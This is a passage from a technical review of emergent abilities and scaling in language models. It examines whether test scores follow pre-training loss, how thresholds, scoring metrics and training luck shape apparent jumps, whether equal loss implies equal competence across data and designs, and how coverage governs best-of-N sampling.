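The most extensive evidence against the scoring explanation comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who plotted test scores against loss instead of model size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. All the tokens came from the same corpus, which had four times as much English as Chinese. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested each model on 12 datasets, one in English and one in Chinese for each of six kinds of task: factual questions, common sense, pronoun resolution, reading comprehension, examinations and mathematical word problems.

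At the same loss, models of all three sizes had nearly the same score. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. This was a useful check because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a model saved halfway through a long run isn't equivalent to one that has finished a short run. When plotted against loss, the finished models' scores also fell largely on common curves. Later work has tested how far this result extends to other data and designs.

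On eight datasets, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (a set of mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The smaller models all stayed near chance on these four, but size alone did not decide the outcome. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens rose above chance, while models of the same size trained on up to 250 billion tokens stayed near it.

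Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under this definition, a small model with more training and a large model with less are equivalent if their losses match. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their corpus and tokenizer, so it can't serve as a general warning level.

Their curves also show scores that start to rise suddenly at the threshold but then climb gradually, so the graph has a bend rather than a vertical step. The bend may be less sharp for GSM8K than for MMLU. Across the saved models, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.80 for MMLU but −0.98 for GSM8K. If scores on both were pure noise above a loss of 2.2, the two correlations should be similar, because the researchers tested the same models on both. The difference suggests that accuracy on GSM8K had begun to rise slowly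 before loss fell to 2.2.

### Whether the bend refutes the scoring explanation

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. One was the probability the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest). The probability stayed near the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, as accuracy did.

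The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that this doesn't show understanding. A model that always chooses option A with certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5 on four-option questions, while one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model's predictions depend on the question, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. In these experiments, the score became better than 0.75 only when the loss was below the threshold.

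Du and colleagues apply the same argument to the LaMDA results of Schaeffer and colleagues, where the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. As Du and colleagues read the graphs, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks shown. They had to infer how the original team had scaled the scores, so their reply is plausible but not certain.

These results refute the simple claim that a continuous score always removes the threshold. They do not refute the broader claim that some smooth change in the model lies behind it. The probability of the right option is itself a nonlinear function of the underlying losses. If the model's log-probability for the right option exceeds that of each of three wrong ones by d nats, the probability of the right option, as a share of the four, is

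e^d / (e^d + 3)

The loss on the answer can fall without changing d. A model may first learn that one of the letters A to D comes next, which raises the probability of all four equally. Its loss on the right answer falls smoothly, but it still guesses among the four. Du and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work in which the perplexity of right and wrong options fell together for most of training and separated only near the end.

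This formula cannot produce the flat part of the curve by itself. Near d = 0, the probability rises by almost 19 percentage points per nat, so a steadily growing margin would raise it visibly from the start. For the curve to stay flat, the margin has to be close to zero for most of training, but it could still grow smoothly. In the invented example below, the margin multiplies by about 2.5 whenever the loss falls by 0.1.

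| Loss | Margin d (nats) | Probability of the right option |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 25.4% |
| 2.3 | 0.05 | 25.9% |
| 2.2 | 0.12 | 27.3% |
| 2.1 | 0.30 | 31.0% |
| 2.0 | 0.75 | 41.4% |

On a graph, this would look like a threshold near a loss of 2.2, although nothing special happens there. For accuracy on the 1,346 questions of C-Eval, the standard error near chance is about 1.2 percentage points, enough to hide the gains in the first two rows. MMLU has over 14,000 questions and a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it could reveal smaller gains if scores didn't also fluctuate between saved models. Du and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether models with losses above the threshold had no ability or very little.

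An average score that stays flat at the level of guessing can also hide changes in performance. In a 2024 study described by Berti and colleagues, Wu and Lo divided MMLU's questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. For a time these trends cancelled out, leaving the overall score flat. The overall score climbed once both were rising.

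The scoring and multiplication explanations could still account for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match and its problems take several steps. The most puzzling finding is that such different tests share a threshold. If one missing skill explains this, it has to matter for law, history and arithmetic in two languages. Familiarity with multiple-choice questions wouldn't explain GSM8K, which doesn't use them, and RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tests are harder, which is probably true but doesn't explain why they all start to improve at about the same loss.

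### Luck in training

Most scaling studies train one model at each size because training is expensive. A sudden improvement could then depend partly on the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and usually the order of its training data. Berti and colleagues report experiments on this by Zhao and others (2026), who are not the team that fine-tuned models on combinations of skills. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and on adding long numbers.

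Near the size at which the ability appeared, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. As size increased, the share of successes and the average accuracy of the successful networks both rose smoothly. If, for example, failures score 5% and successes 90%, and 30%, 50% and 70% of networks succeed at three successive sizes, the average score rises from about 31% to 48% to 65%. But a researcher who trains only one network per size has about a one-in-four chance of seeing 5%, 5% and 90%, which looks like a jump at the largest size.

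Zhao's team found two clusters in language models too. They took Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset part of the final layers, and continued training 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. The clusters remained when the team used a continuous score based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. The change from one cluster to two was abrupt, and the team interpret it as marking the minimum capacity needed for the ability.

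This supports the explanation based on a missing skill, because networks that either find a mechanism or fail to find it should form two clusters, while multiplying many gradually improving steps normally would not produce them. But resetting a trained model's last layers is much less drastic than training a new model, so the experiment can't show how much luck matters for full-sized models. Du and colleagues' results suggest that luck mattered little for their models. The three they trained on trillions of tokens all began to improve at about the same loss, which would be a surprising coincidence if each had depended on a lucky seed.

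Comparing many unrelated models has a similar smoothing effect. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. But models of the same size on the leaderboard differ in training data, design and fine-tuning. If each model family had a jump at a different size, the average over families would still be smooth.

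### Predicting a threshold in advance

The best way to predict a jump depends on its cause. If small models have a low but nonzero success rate, researchers can measure it by sampling many answers. Hu and others (2023), whose work Berti and colleagues review, sample until the model produces a correct answer and estimate its success rate from the number of attempts. This can detect rates far below one in a hundred. Hu and others fitted a scaling law to such rates, but only for models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. The method suits tasks that require a model to get many steps right, but it would not predict an ability that depends on a mechanism the smaller models entirely lack.

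Snell and others (2024) instead fine-tuned small models on the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts when larger models will show the ability without fine-tuning. The formula worked for models up to four times the scale of those they had tested. They also found that models trained on better data acquired abilities earlier, so a threshold measured on one corpus may not hold for another.

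Chen and others (2024) predict the loss from the amount of computation, then the test score from the loss. Their relative errors were about 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion. The method works for scores beyond a threshold that researchers have already located, so it's more useful for estimating how far an ability will improve than for predicting when it will begin. Gu and colleagues' law for the minimum frequency a fact needs for a model to learn it comes closer to predicting a threshold from theory. Berti and colleagues report that the law also held for Wikipedia facts in several families of open models, but it covers individual facts, not skills such as algebra.

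### Telling the explanations apart

A graph of scores against model size is rarely enough to identify the cause of a jump. The following table lists experiments that could identify it, ideally run on models just below and just above the size at which the jump occurs.

| Cause of the jump | Result to expect from the smaller models | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Partial credit or a larger test reveals steady progress | Rescoring the same answers removes the jump |
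| Multiplication | Each step succeeds fairly often when the model gets the correct earlier steps | Longer versions of the task improve later, by an amount that the step success rates predict |
| One missing skill | One step fails at the level of guessing, even after many attempts | Networks with different seeds form two clusters, and disabling one mechanism in a successful network removes the ability |
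| Threshold in a graph | Single skills and some pairs work, but most larger combinations fail | Adding text that links two groups of skills improves many combinations that the new text doesn't contain |

More than one cause can operate at once. For instance, the composite tasks in open models mostly emerged after their parts, which fits both multiplication and a graph of prerequisites. Testing each part separately in the same saved version of the model would help distinguish the two. If the model succeeds at each of two parts 90% of the time and at the composite about 81% of the time, multiplying the parts' success rates is enough to explain the result. If it almost always fails the composite, it lacks something that tests of the parts don't measure.

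To investigate the bend at a loss of 2.2, researchers could test saved models with a loss just above that value. They could give these models the first steps of a GSM8K solution and ask for the next one. For MMLU, they could measure the margin between the right and wrong options in each subject. A small margin that grew steadily in every subject would favour a smooth cause. If the margin stayed at zero and then began to grow in all subjects at once, a shared missing skill would be much more likely.

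## Whether equal loss means equal competence

Du and colleagues found that models of three sizes had nearly the same test scores whenever they had the same loss. Every framework discussed so far relies on some version of this result, because each uses a model's loss to infer its abilities, regardless of how the model reached that loss. The premise is that two models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer have the same competence if they have the same loss on held-out text.

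The premise can be weak or strong. Let L be a model's loss and C_s its competence on skill s. The weak version concerns average competence, and it compares only models from one training recipe, which may differ in size and length of training:

average of C_s over all skills = f(L)

The strong version covers each skill separately and uses the same functions for every recipe:

C_s = f_s(L) for every skill s

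Neither version requires the function to be smooth or known in advance. An ability that appears suddenly at a loss of 2.2 satisfies the premise, as long as it appears at that loss in every model.

Arora and Goyal need only the weaker assumption that loss determines the overall share of mistakes. Their theorem holds for any distribution of those mistakes over skills. The quantization model needs the stronger assumption that two networks with the same loss have learned the same quanta, at least if they were trained on the same text.

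### One curve for many designs

The broadest test comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They varied one ingredient of the recipe at a time and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to test questions. For each recipe, the points roughly followed a curve of the form

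L_task = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach on the text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted constants. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost no difference to the curve. Neither did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect, but changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

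The table below gives some of their results for models with about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and this version of the Pile leaves out copyrighted text. PIQA, like HellaSwag, tests common sense. All values are losses, and the average also includes two science tests.

| Training data | Design | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | Average of five tests |
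|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

When trained on the same data, the two designs have similar losses on most tests. The largest gap between their average test losses is 0.16 nats, for the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Models about an eighth smaller, also trained on FineWeb-Edu, have a loss on text 0.08 nats higher and an average test loss about 0.3 nats higher. At that ratio, the 0.16-nat gap corresponds to about 0.04 nats of loss on text.

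The models trained on the Pile and on C4 have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text and similar average losses over the five tests, but they differ widely on individual tests. The C4 models' loss is about 0.3 nats lower on HellaSwag and 0.4 lower on PIQA, but between 0.5 and 0.9 higher on MMLU. Equal loss on a common text therefore does not determine the loss on each test when the training data differ.

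These test results are losses rather than scores. In the usual version of MMLU, the answer is one of four letters, so a model that split its probability evenly among them would have a loss of 1.39 nats. Every model in the table has a higher loss than that, so much of the difference on MMLU probably reflects how well the models have learned the format. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on the harder science test, ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the right answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other tests. The study is strong evidence that one loss determines another, but weaker evidence about competence.

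There may also be exceptions among models trained on the same data. Some published models did not fall on the curve for their data, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. They also cite a 2024 study by Saunshi and others in which gradually adding layers to a network during training changed the accuracy it reached at a given loss.

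Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared accuracy with loss in models of 14 to 600 million parameters, all trained on samples of a single corpus, Dolma-3. Some models trained on each document once, some up to 64 times, and others also on paraphrases that a small language model had written as questions, FAQs, mathematics or tables. The researchers plotted mean accuracy on five tests against loss on held-out text, and all the runs fell on one curve. They call the loss "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability", meaning that once the loss is known, nothing else about a run would improve a prediction of its capability.

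On average, practice with questions and answers raised test scores by no more than the fall in loss would suggest. This is good evidence for the weak version, because such practice might have been expected to help more. But a mean over five tests could hide opposite changes on individual tests, like those between the Pile and C4 models. The paraphrases also came from the same documents as the original text, so the study compares ways of using one corpus rather than different corpora.

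### Forecasting in two steps

If the loss determines the score, a developer can predict a planned model's score by first predicting its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, write that researchers agree little on how to make such forecasts. Some predict the score from the general loss, while others, including the developers of Meta's Llama 3, use a loss specific to the task.

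Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a two-step forecast of the flagship model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge. The researchers first trained small models with up to 10²² arithmetic operations each and fitted a line relating computation to loss on the right answers. They extended this line to predict the loss of the flagship, which has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss on the right answers to accuracy and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the flagship used nearly 4,000 times as much computation as the largest small model.

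The small models alone could not have determined the upper part of the S-shaped curve, so the researchers added models from the earlier Llama 2 family, which had different training data and a different tokenizer. The second step therefore assumed that models with the same loss on the right answers have the same accuracy, despite these differences. This assumption resembles the strong version of the premise, but it concerns the loss on the right answers, which is much closer to the test than the average loss on text.

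Bhagia and others (2024) applied a similar method to two OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using about 1% of the computation needed to train them. Their forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

A small error in forecasting loss can become a large error in forecasting accuracy. If accuracy rises by 20 points while the loss falls by 0.1 nats, a loss forecast that is wrong by 0.03 nats puts the accuracy forecast off by 6 points. Where accuracy barely changes with loss, the same error would hardly matter. A successful forecast shows only that the relation between loss and score held for that model and test, so a developer would need to check it again after changing the data.

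### How the wrong options affect the score

The loss on the right answer does not determine whether a model chooses it, because the choice also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, describe how a multiple-choice question is scored. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the right option among all possible continuations. Dividing this by the total probability of the listed options gives the right option's share. The model gets the question right if no other option has a larger share.

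The invented cases below show how much the wrong options matter.

| Case | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Each of the other two | Loss on the right option | Right option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 40% | right |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.92 | 40% | wrong |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 40% | right |
| D | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.53 | 40% | wrong |

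Cases A and B have the same loss but different results. If C and D are an earlier and a later version of one model, the loss falls by 1.4 nats while the answer changes from right to wrong. The later version gives both leading options more probability, but the increase is larger for the wrong one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the score with training compute across the models in each family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right option. Only about 40% did when the score was the right option's share of the probability given to all the options. The Brier score did no better than this share, and the correlations for accuracy were lower still. The scores followed this order of predictability at least 82% of the time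 across benchmarks, families and ways of summarising the correlations.

They add that these effects may not cancel out when averaged over questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes whether the model answers correctly only if one of the two can rival the right option in probability, and the average loss doesn't show how often that happens. More capable models tended to give more probability to both the right and the wrong options, but at a given probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A better forecast might therefore need a separate trend for every option of every question, and they leave open whether anyone can fit such trends reliably.

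This explains why scores are hard to predict, but it doesn't refute the weak version of the premise. Two models with the same recipe and the same loss may also give similar probabilities to the wrong options, in which case their scores will match even if nobody could have predicted them. The single curves that Du et al. and Qin et al. found suggest that this often happens.

The distinction matters for the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption. Arora and Goyal's cloze loss depends on the right option's share of the total probability given to the options, so an even split between two options gives a loss of log 2. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss without dividing by that total, so their curves do not directly test the assumption. But Arora and Goyal's definition of a mistake avoids part of the problem. If the loss on a question is below 1/2 nat, the right option's share is above 60%, so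 no wrong option can have a larger share.

### What the 39% counts

Lourie and colleagues report that scaling was predictable on only 18 (39%) of the 46 tests in a 2024 study by Gadre and others. On those 18, the score followed a straight line when plotted against an exponential of the loss. On the other 28, the score got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to reveal a clear curve, or showed no trend.

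The 39% is a share of tests in one collection, not the success rate of forecasts or the share of models for which the premise holds. A score that jumps or even worsens can still depend only on the loss. It fails Lourie and colleagues' criterion because it is hard to extrapolate from small models. Only the noisy cases directly suggest that models with equal loss have unequal scores, and some of that noise may come from tests with too few questions or from models scoring near chance. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they averaged over many tests, which fits the weak version.

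A study's setup can also change the shape of the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that appeared in both this study and another one. On CommonsenseQA, the score rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in the first study but not in the second, whose models covered a narrower range of losses.

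Their comparison of validation texts counts more against the strong version of the claim. They trained models on C4 and on RedPajama and compared their HellaSwag scores at equal loss. When the validation text was C4, the two groups fell on the same curve. When it was a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at equal loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on code.

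A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A C4 model has to be larger or train for longer to reach the same loss on code, and the extra scale also improves its English. Matching the two groups on code loss therefore compares stronger C4 models with weaker RedPajama models. No single validation text avoids this problem, because each one weights skills differently. For models trained on different data, "equal loss" is meaningful only with respect to a particular text.

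### Equal loss with unequal abilities

Differences can also appear when the data and the tokenizer are the same. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with five low-rank methods, which save memory by restricting a network's weight matrices, or the updates to those matrices, to a simpler form. All the models were trained on C4. The paper reports perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss. For the models with 350 million parameters, the table gives the loss in nats, converted from perplexity, and averages calculated from their scores on 11 tests.

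| Method | Loss | ReCoRD | Average of 11 tests | Average without ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.97 | 45.4 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| GaLore | 2.99 | 41.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Fira | 2.86 | 47.0 | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | 2.97 | 55.5 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| SLTrain | 3.03 | 52.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 |
| ReLoRA | 3.40 | 42.4 | 39.2 | 38.8 |

Ordinary training and CoLA differ by less than 0.01 nats in loss but by ten points on ReCoRD, a test in which a model reads a news story and fills a gap in a statement about it. Fira and SLTrain differ by 0.17 nats in loss but have the same average score over all the tests.

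The evidence from the averages is weak. Several tests are small or have scores close to chance, and the number of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.6 points. Without ReCoRD, Fira has both the lowest loss and the highest average. But the difference on ReCoRD is far larger than its standard error of about 0.5 points. Each method had only one training run per size, but CoLA also beat ordinary training on ReCoRD by 4.5 points at 60 million parameters and by 5.6 points at 130 million, so luck in a single run probably doesn't explain the difference. CoLA replaces the network's usual layers with narrower ones, so the result resembles the earlier comparison of attention with gated convolutions, where a small gap in average loss came with a large gap in recalling names.

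Loss was still a good general guide. Shivagunde and colleagues predicted average test scores from loss alone across 90 saved models of all three sizes. When they left out one size at a time, predictions for the omitted size correlated at 0.87 with the actual averages. Adding eight measurements of the networks' weights, internal activity and training path raised the correlation to 0.91. Much of that correlation comes from comparing models of very different sizes or stages of training, so it doesn't show that loss can rank two similar models.

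In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found a larger contrast when they taught existing models a new language. They continued training Llama 2 on Basque text, either alone or with English making up a fifth of the tokens. They then tested the models on Basque examinations, reading, and in-context learning, which is the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. Each prompt in the in-context learning test contains several short lists, each followed by, say, its largest number, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new list. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

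| Training | Perplexity on Basque text | Accuracy on Basque tests | Accuracy on inferring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 13.66 | 29.5% | 49.2% |
| Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| English in the first tenth of training only | 2.65 | 42.4% | 46.3% |

The model trained only on Basque predicted Basque text very slightly better than the one trained on both languages, but scored seven points lower on the Basque tests. Saved versions of a smaller Llama 2 model may explain the gap. When that model was trained without English, its ability to infer rules from a few examples fell almost to zero in the first few steps and recovered only partly. The loss on Basque text did not reflect this drop, because continuing a Basque article seldom requires inferring a rule from examples.

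The effect depends on the starting model. For Llama 3.1, which was already better at Basque, leaving out English lowered accuracy by only one point. The training data also differ between the two runs, so the result does not strictly contradict the premise. But it shows that changing a fifth of the data can change competence without a matching change in loss, and that validation loss can reveal that a skill has been lost only if predicting the validation text requires that skill.

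### Differences that the loss cannot detect

*Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) argues that models with equal test loss can in principle differ in competence, even with unlimited data. Its simplest example is a language whose sentences consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". Two rules define the language: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the language. Test loss therefore doesn't measure whether a model given this prompt would still follow the first rule by adding "bb".

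They trained small transformers on this language and gave them prompts that broke the second rule. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the models' completions kept the first rule for 43.7% of the prompts. They then trained two more versions, one with an added objective that encouraged keeping the first rule and the other with an added objective that discouraged it. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the ordinary model, but they followed the first rule at very different rates.

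Very few prompts have zero probability in real text, so a second argument covers prompts that are merely rare. Suppose that a distribution p can do in-context learning. Reizinger and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of text, that for any ε > 0 another distribution has a KL divergence from p of at most ε but gives the wrong answer to a sufficiently long prompt. They construct it by swapping the probabilities of the best and second-best answers after that prompt and leaving nearly everything else unchanged. Long prompts of a particular form are so rare that the swap adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

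The cost is easy to calculate. If a prompt has probability π, and its two leading answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, exchanging them adds

π (p₁ − p₂) log(p₁/p₂)

to the excess entropy. For a prompt that occurs once in a million times, with p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.2, this is about 0.0000006 nats. No practical measurement of the loss would notice it, although the model's first choice would be wrong every time.

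This proves that the strong version cannot follow from the loss alone. But the proof constructs the bad distribution directly, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the abilities of real models to the inductive biases of networks and training methods. The similar curves of Llama and Mamba in *LLMs on the Line* (Wieland Brendel co-wrote both papers) suggest that common designs share many of these biases. If so, the premise holds because developers train models in similar ways, and a new method could make it fail without changing the loss.

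### Estimating skills from test scores

Another approach leaves out the loss and uses the factors that researchers extract from many models' test scores. Lourie and colleagues mention it as one of the alternatives to forecasting from pre-training loss. In the best-known version, by Ruan and others (2024), a few factors account for nearly all the variation between published models. Each model has a value S_k on each factor k, and a formula links these values to its score on a task t:

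log [score / (1 − score)] = b_t + Σ w_tk S_k

The weights w_tk describe how much the task depends on each factor, and b_t describes how easy the task is. Within a family of models, each S_k rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but every family has its own line. The formula for the task would still apply to two families even if one needed ten times as much computation as the other to reach the same level.

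Unlike comparing losses, this method doesn't require a common tokenizer or validation text, and it can include models whose developers have never published a loss. Researchers can also fit the formula to existing models instead of training dozens of small ones. Ruan and others used the formula to predict how some abilities that seem to appear suddenly would develop in larger models, and how models such as GPT-4 would perform on longer tasks, based on simpler tests.

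However, the factors reflect only what the chosen tests measure. If one model family has trained on material that resembles a benchmark, its factor values may rise without a matching gain on other tasks. The factors would also miss any ability that no test in the table requires. The approach must still assume that two models with the same factor values will do equally well on a new task. This assumption is weaker with three factors than with a single loss, but the CoLA result shows how it could fail. Factors that fit most of the variation in 11 tests might still predict ReCoRD poorly.

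### How much of the premise survives

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, adopt a version between the two extremes. They assume that models with the same training data and the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and use it to compare model designs with little compute, for example to decide where to place a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals in a suitable range. Lourie is the lead author of both papers, and the later one still cites the 39%. This is consistent with the correspondence, since a score can depend only on the loss and still be hard to forecast.

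The evidence supports this assumption for averages over many tests when the data are fixed and the training methods are fairly standard. The evidence is less convincing for individual capabilities. The ReCoRD results contradict the assumption for one test, though only in small models. The curves in *LLMs on the Line* are also consistent with differences in average test loss equivalent to about 0.04 nats of loss on text. A design that lowers the loss by 0.01 nats may therefore not improve anything a user would notice, but a reduction of 0.3 nats on the same data almost certainly means that the model is more capable overall.

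Equal loss does not guarantee equal competence when models are trained on different data. Such models can have equal loss on one text but very different results on particular tests, and the choice of validation text can reverse their ranking by loss. This limits the quantization model most, because it assumes the same list of quanta for every network. That assumption may be a reasonable approximation for networks of one design trained on one corpus, but it gives no basis for using loss to infer the skills of a model trained on other text.

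Arora and Goyal's theorem is less affected, because it does not assume that equal loss means equal competence on each skill. Its weak point is the step from loss to the share of mistakes, which requires a constant factor of about 1.1 to hold for every model compared. No study described here measures that factor. A direct test would give the same cloze questions about ordinary text to pairs of models with matching loss but different designs, with enough questions on each skill to distinguish a real difference from chance.

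## Why loss can mislead about a model after further training

Even if equal loss guaranteed equal competence, this would hold only for models that have had no training after pre-training, and only when they answer each question once, on text like their training text. Few people use a model this way. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and often continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. They may also sample many answers to a question and keep the best. The results then depend partly on how much probability the model gives to good answers on its worst prompts and how well its abilities survive changes to its parameters, neither of which the average loss measures.

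### Two models with the same loss

Suppose every prompt has one good response of 100 tokens, which people always give, so all the loss is excess entropy. Model A gives each token of that response a probability of 99.3%, or about 50% for the whole response. Model B always produces the good response on 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% it gives that response a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million. Both models have an average loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, per response.

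In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N responses and a checker, such as a program that tests code, picks the best one. If each response is good with probability p, at least one is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows the share of prompts that each model solves.

| Samples, N | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 97% | 95% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 95% |
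| 1,000 | 100% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 98% |

Model B is far better on a first answer, but model A overtakes it at five samples. Model B would also be harder to improve by reinforcement learning, because on the prompts it fails, it would almost never produce a good response to reward. Any improvement on those prompts would have to carry over from other prompts.

### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

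Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this difference with what they call the coverage profile. Let π(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x under a reference distribution, such as the one that produced the training text, and let π̂(y|x) be the model's probability. Then

Cov_N = Pr[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

where y is drawn from the reference distribution. Despite its name, the profile counts failures. It is the share of reference responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability they should have, so lower is better. At N = 16, it is 0 for model A and 5% for model B. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and an average can hide a bad tail.

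Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to succeed. If Cov_M is at most one half and the model draws at least 2M log(1/ε) samples, its success rate is at most Cov_M + ε below the reference's. With M = 16 and ε = 0.01, 148 samples are enough, and the shortfall is at most 1 percentage point for model A and 6 percentage points for model B.

A converse also holds. For any model and any N of at least 2, best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of Cov_2N on some task. One such task is to produce any response to which the model gives at most 1/(2N) of the reference probability. Even with N samples, the model succeeds at most half as often as the reference does with one.

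Coverage is "necessary" in the sense that poor coverage causes failure on at least one task, though it may not on others. A math problem may have many correct solutions, and a model that rarely produces the usual ones could still produce another. Chen and colleagues allow for this with a weaker version of the coverage profile, based only on the final answer.

The training text also has to contain good responses. If responses drawn from its distribution would be correct 10% of the time, a model with a profile of 1% at N/10 can have a shortfall of about 10% with roughly N samples.

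### Why coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy

A low loss does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues show that

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

for N above e, where KL is the divergence for the whole response. For models A and B, this gives a limit of 39% at N = 16, compared with the true values of 0 and 5%.

The limit is much worse for long responses, because the divergence adds up over tokens. With an excess of 0.16 nats per token, the re-fitted figure for Chinchilla, a 500-token response has a divergence of 80 nats. The limit then gives no information until N exceeds about 10³⁵. Sampling can't really need that many samples, since people use it for long answers.

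Coverage can be good even when the divergence is enormous, because each failure counts only once, however bad it is. Suppose a response has a true frequency of one in 1,000. A training set of 500 examples has a 61% chance of not containing it. If it is missing, a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.1%.

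Chen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to general classes of models. It concerns the model in the class that gives the highest probability to n training examples, and it assumes that the class contains the true distribution. Let M(s) be the number of models needed to approximate the whole class, so that every model is within s of one of them in the log-probability of every response. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_N is at most a constant times

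F / log N + [log M(c log N) + log(1/δ)] / n

where c is a constant and F is the smallest value of log M(s)/n + s over all s. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second uses only a coarse approximation of the class, and neither term contains the length of the response explicitly.

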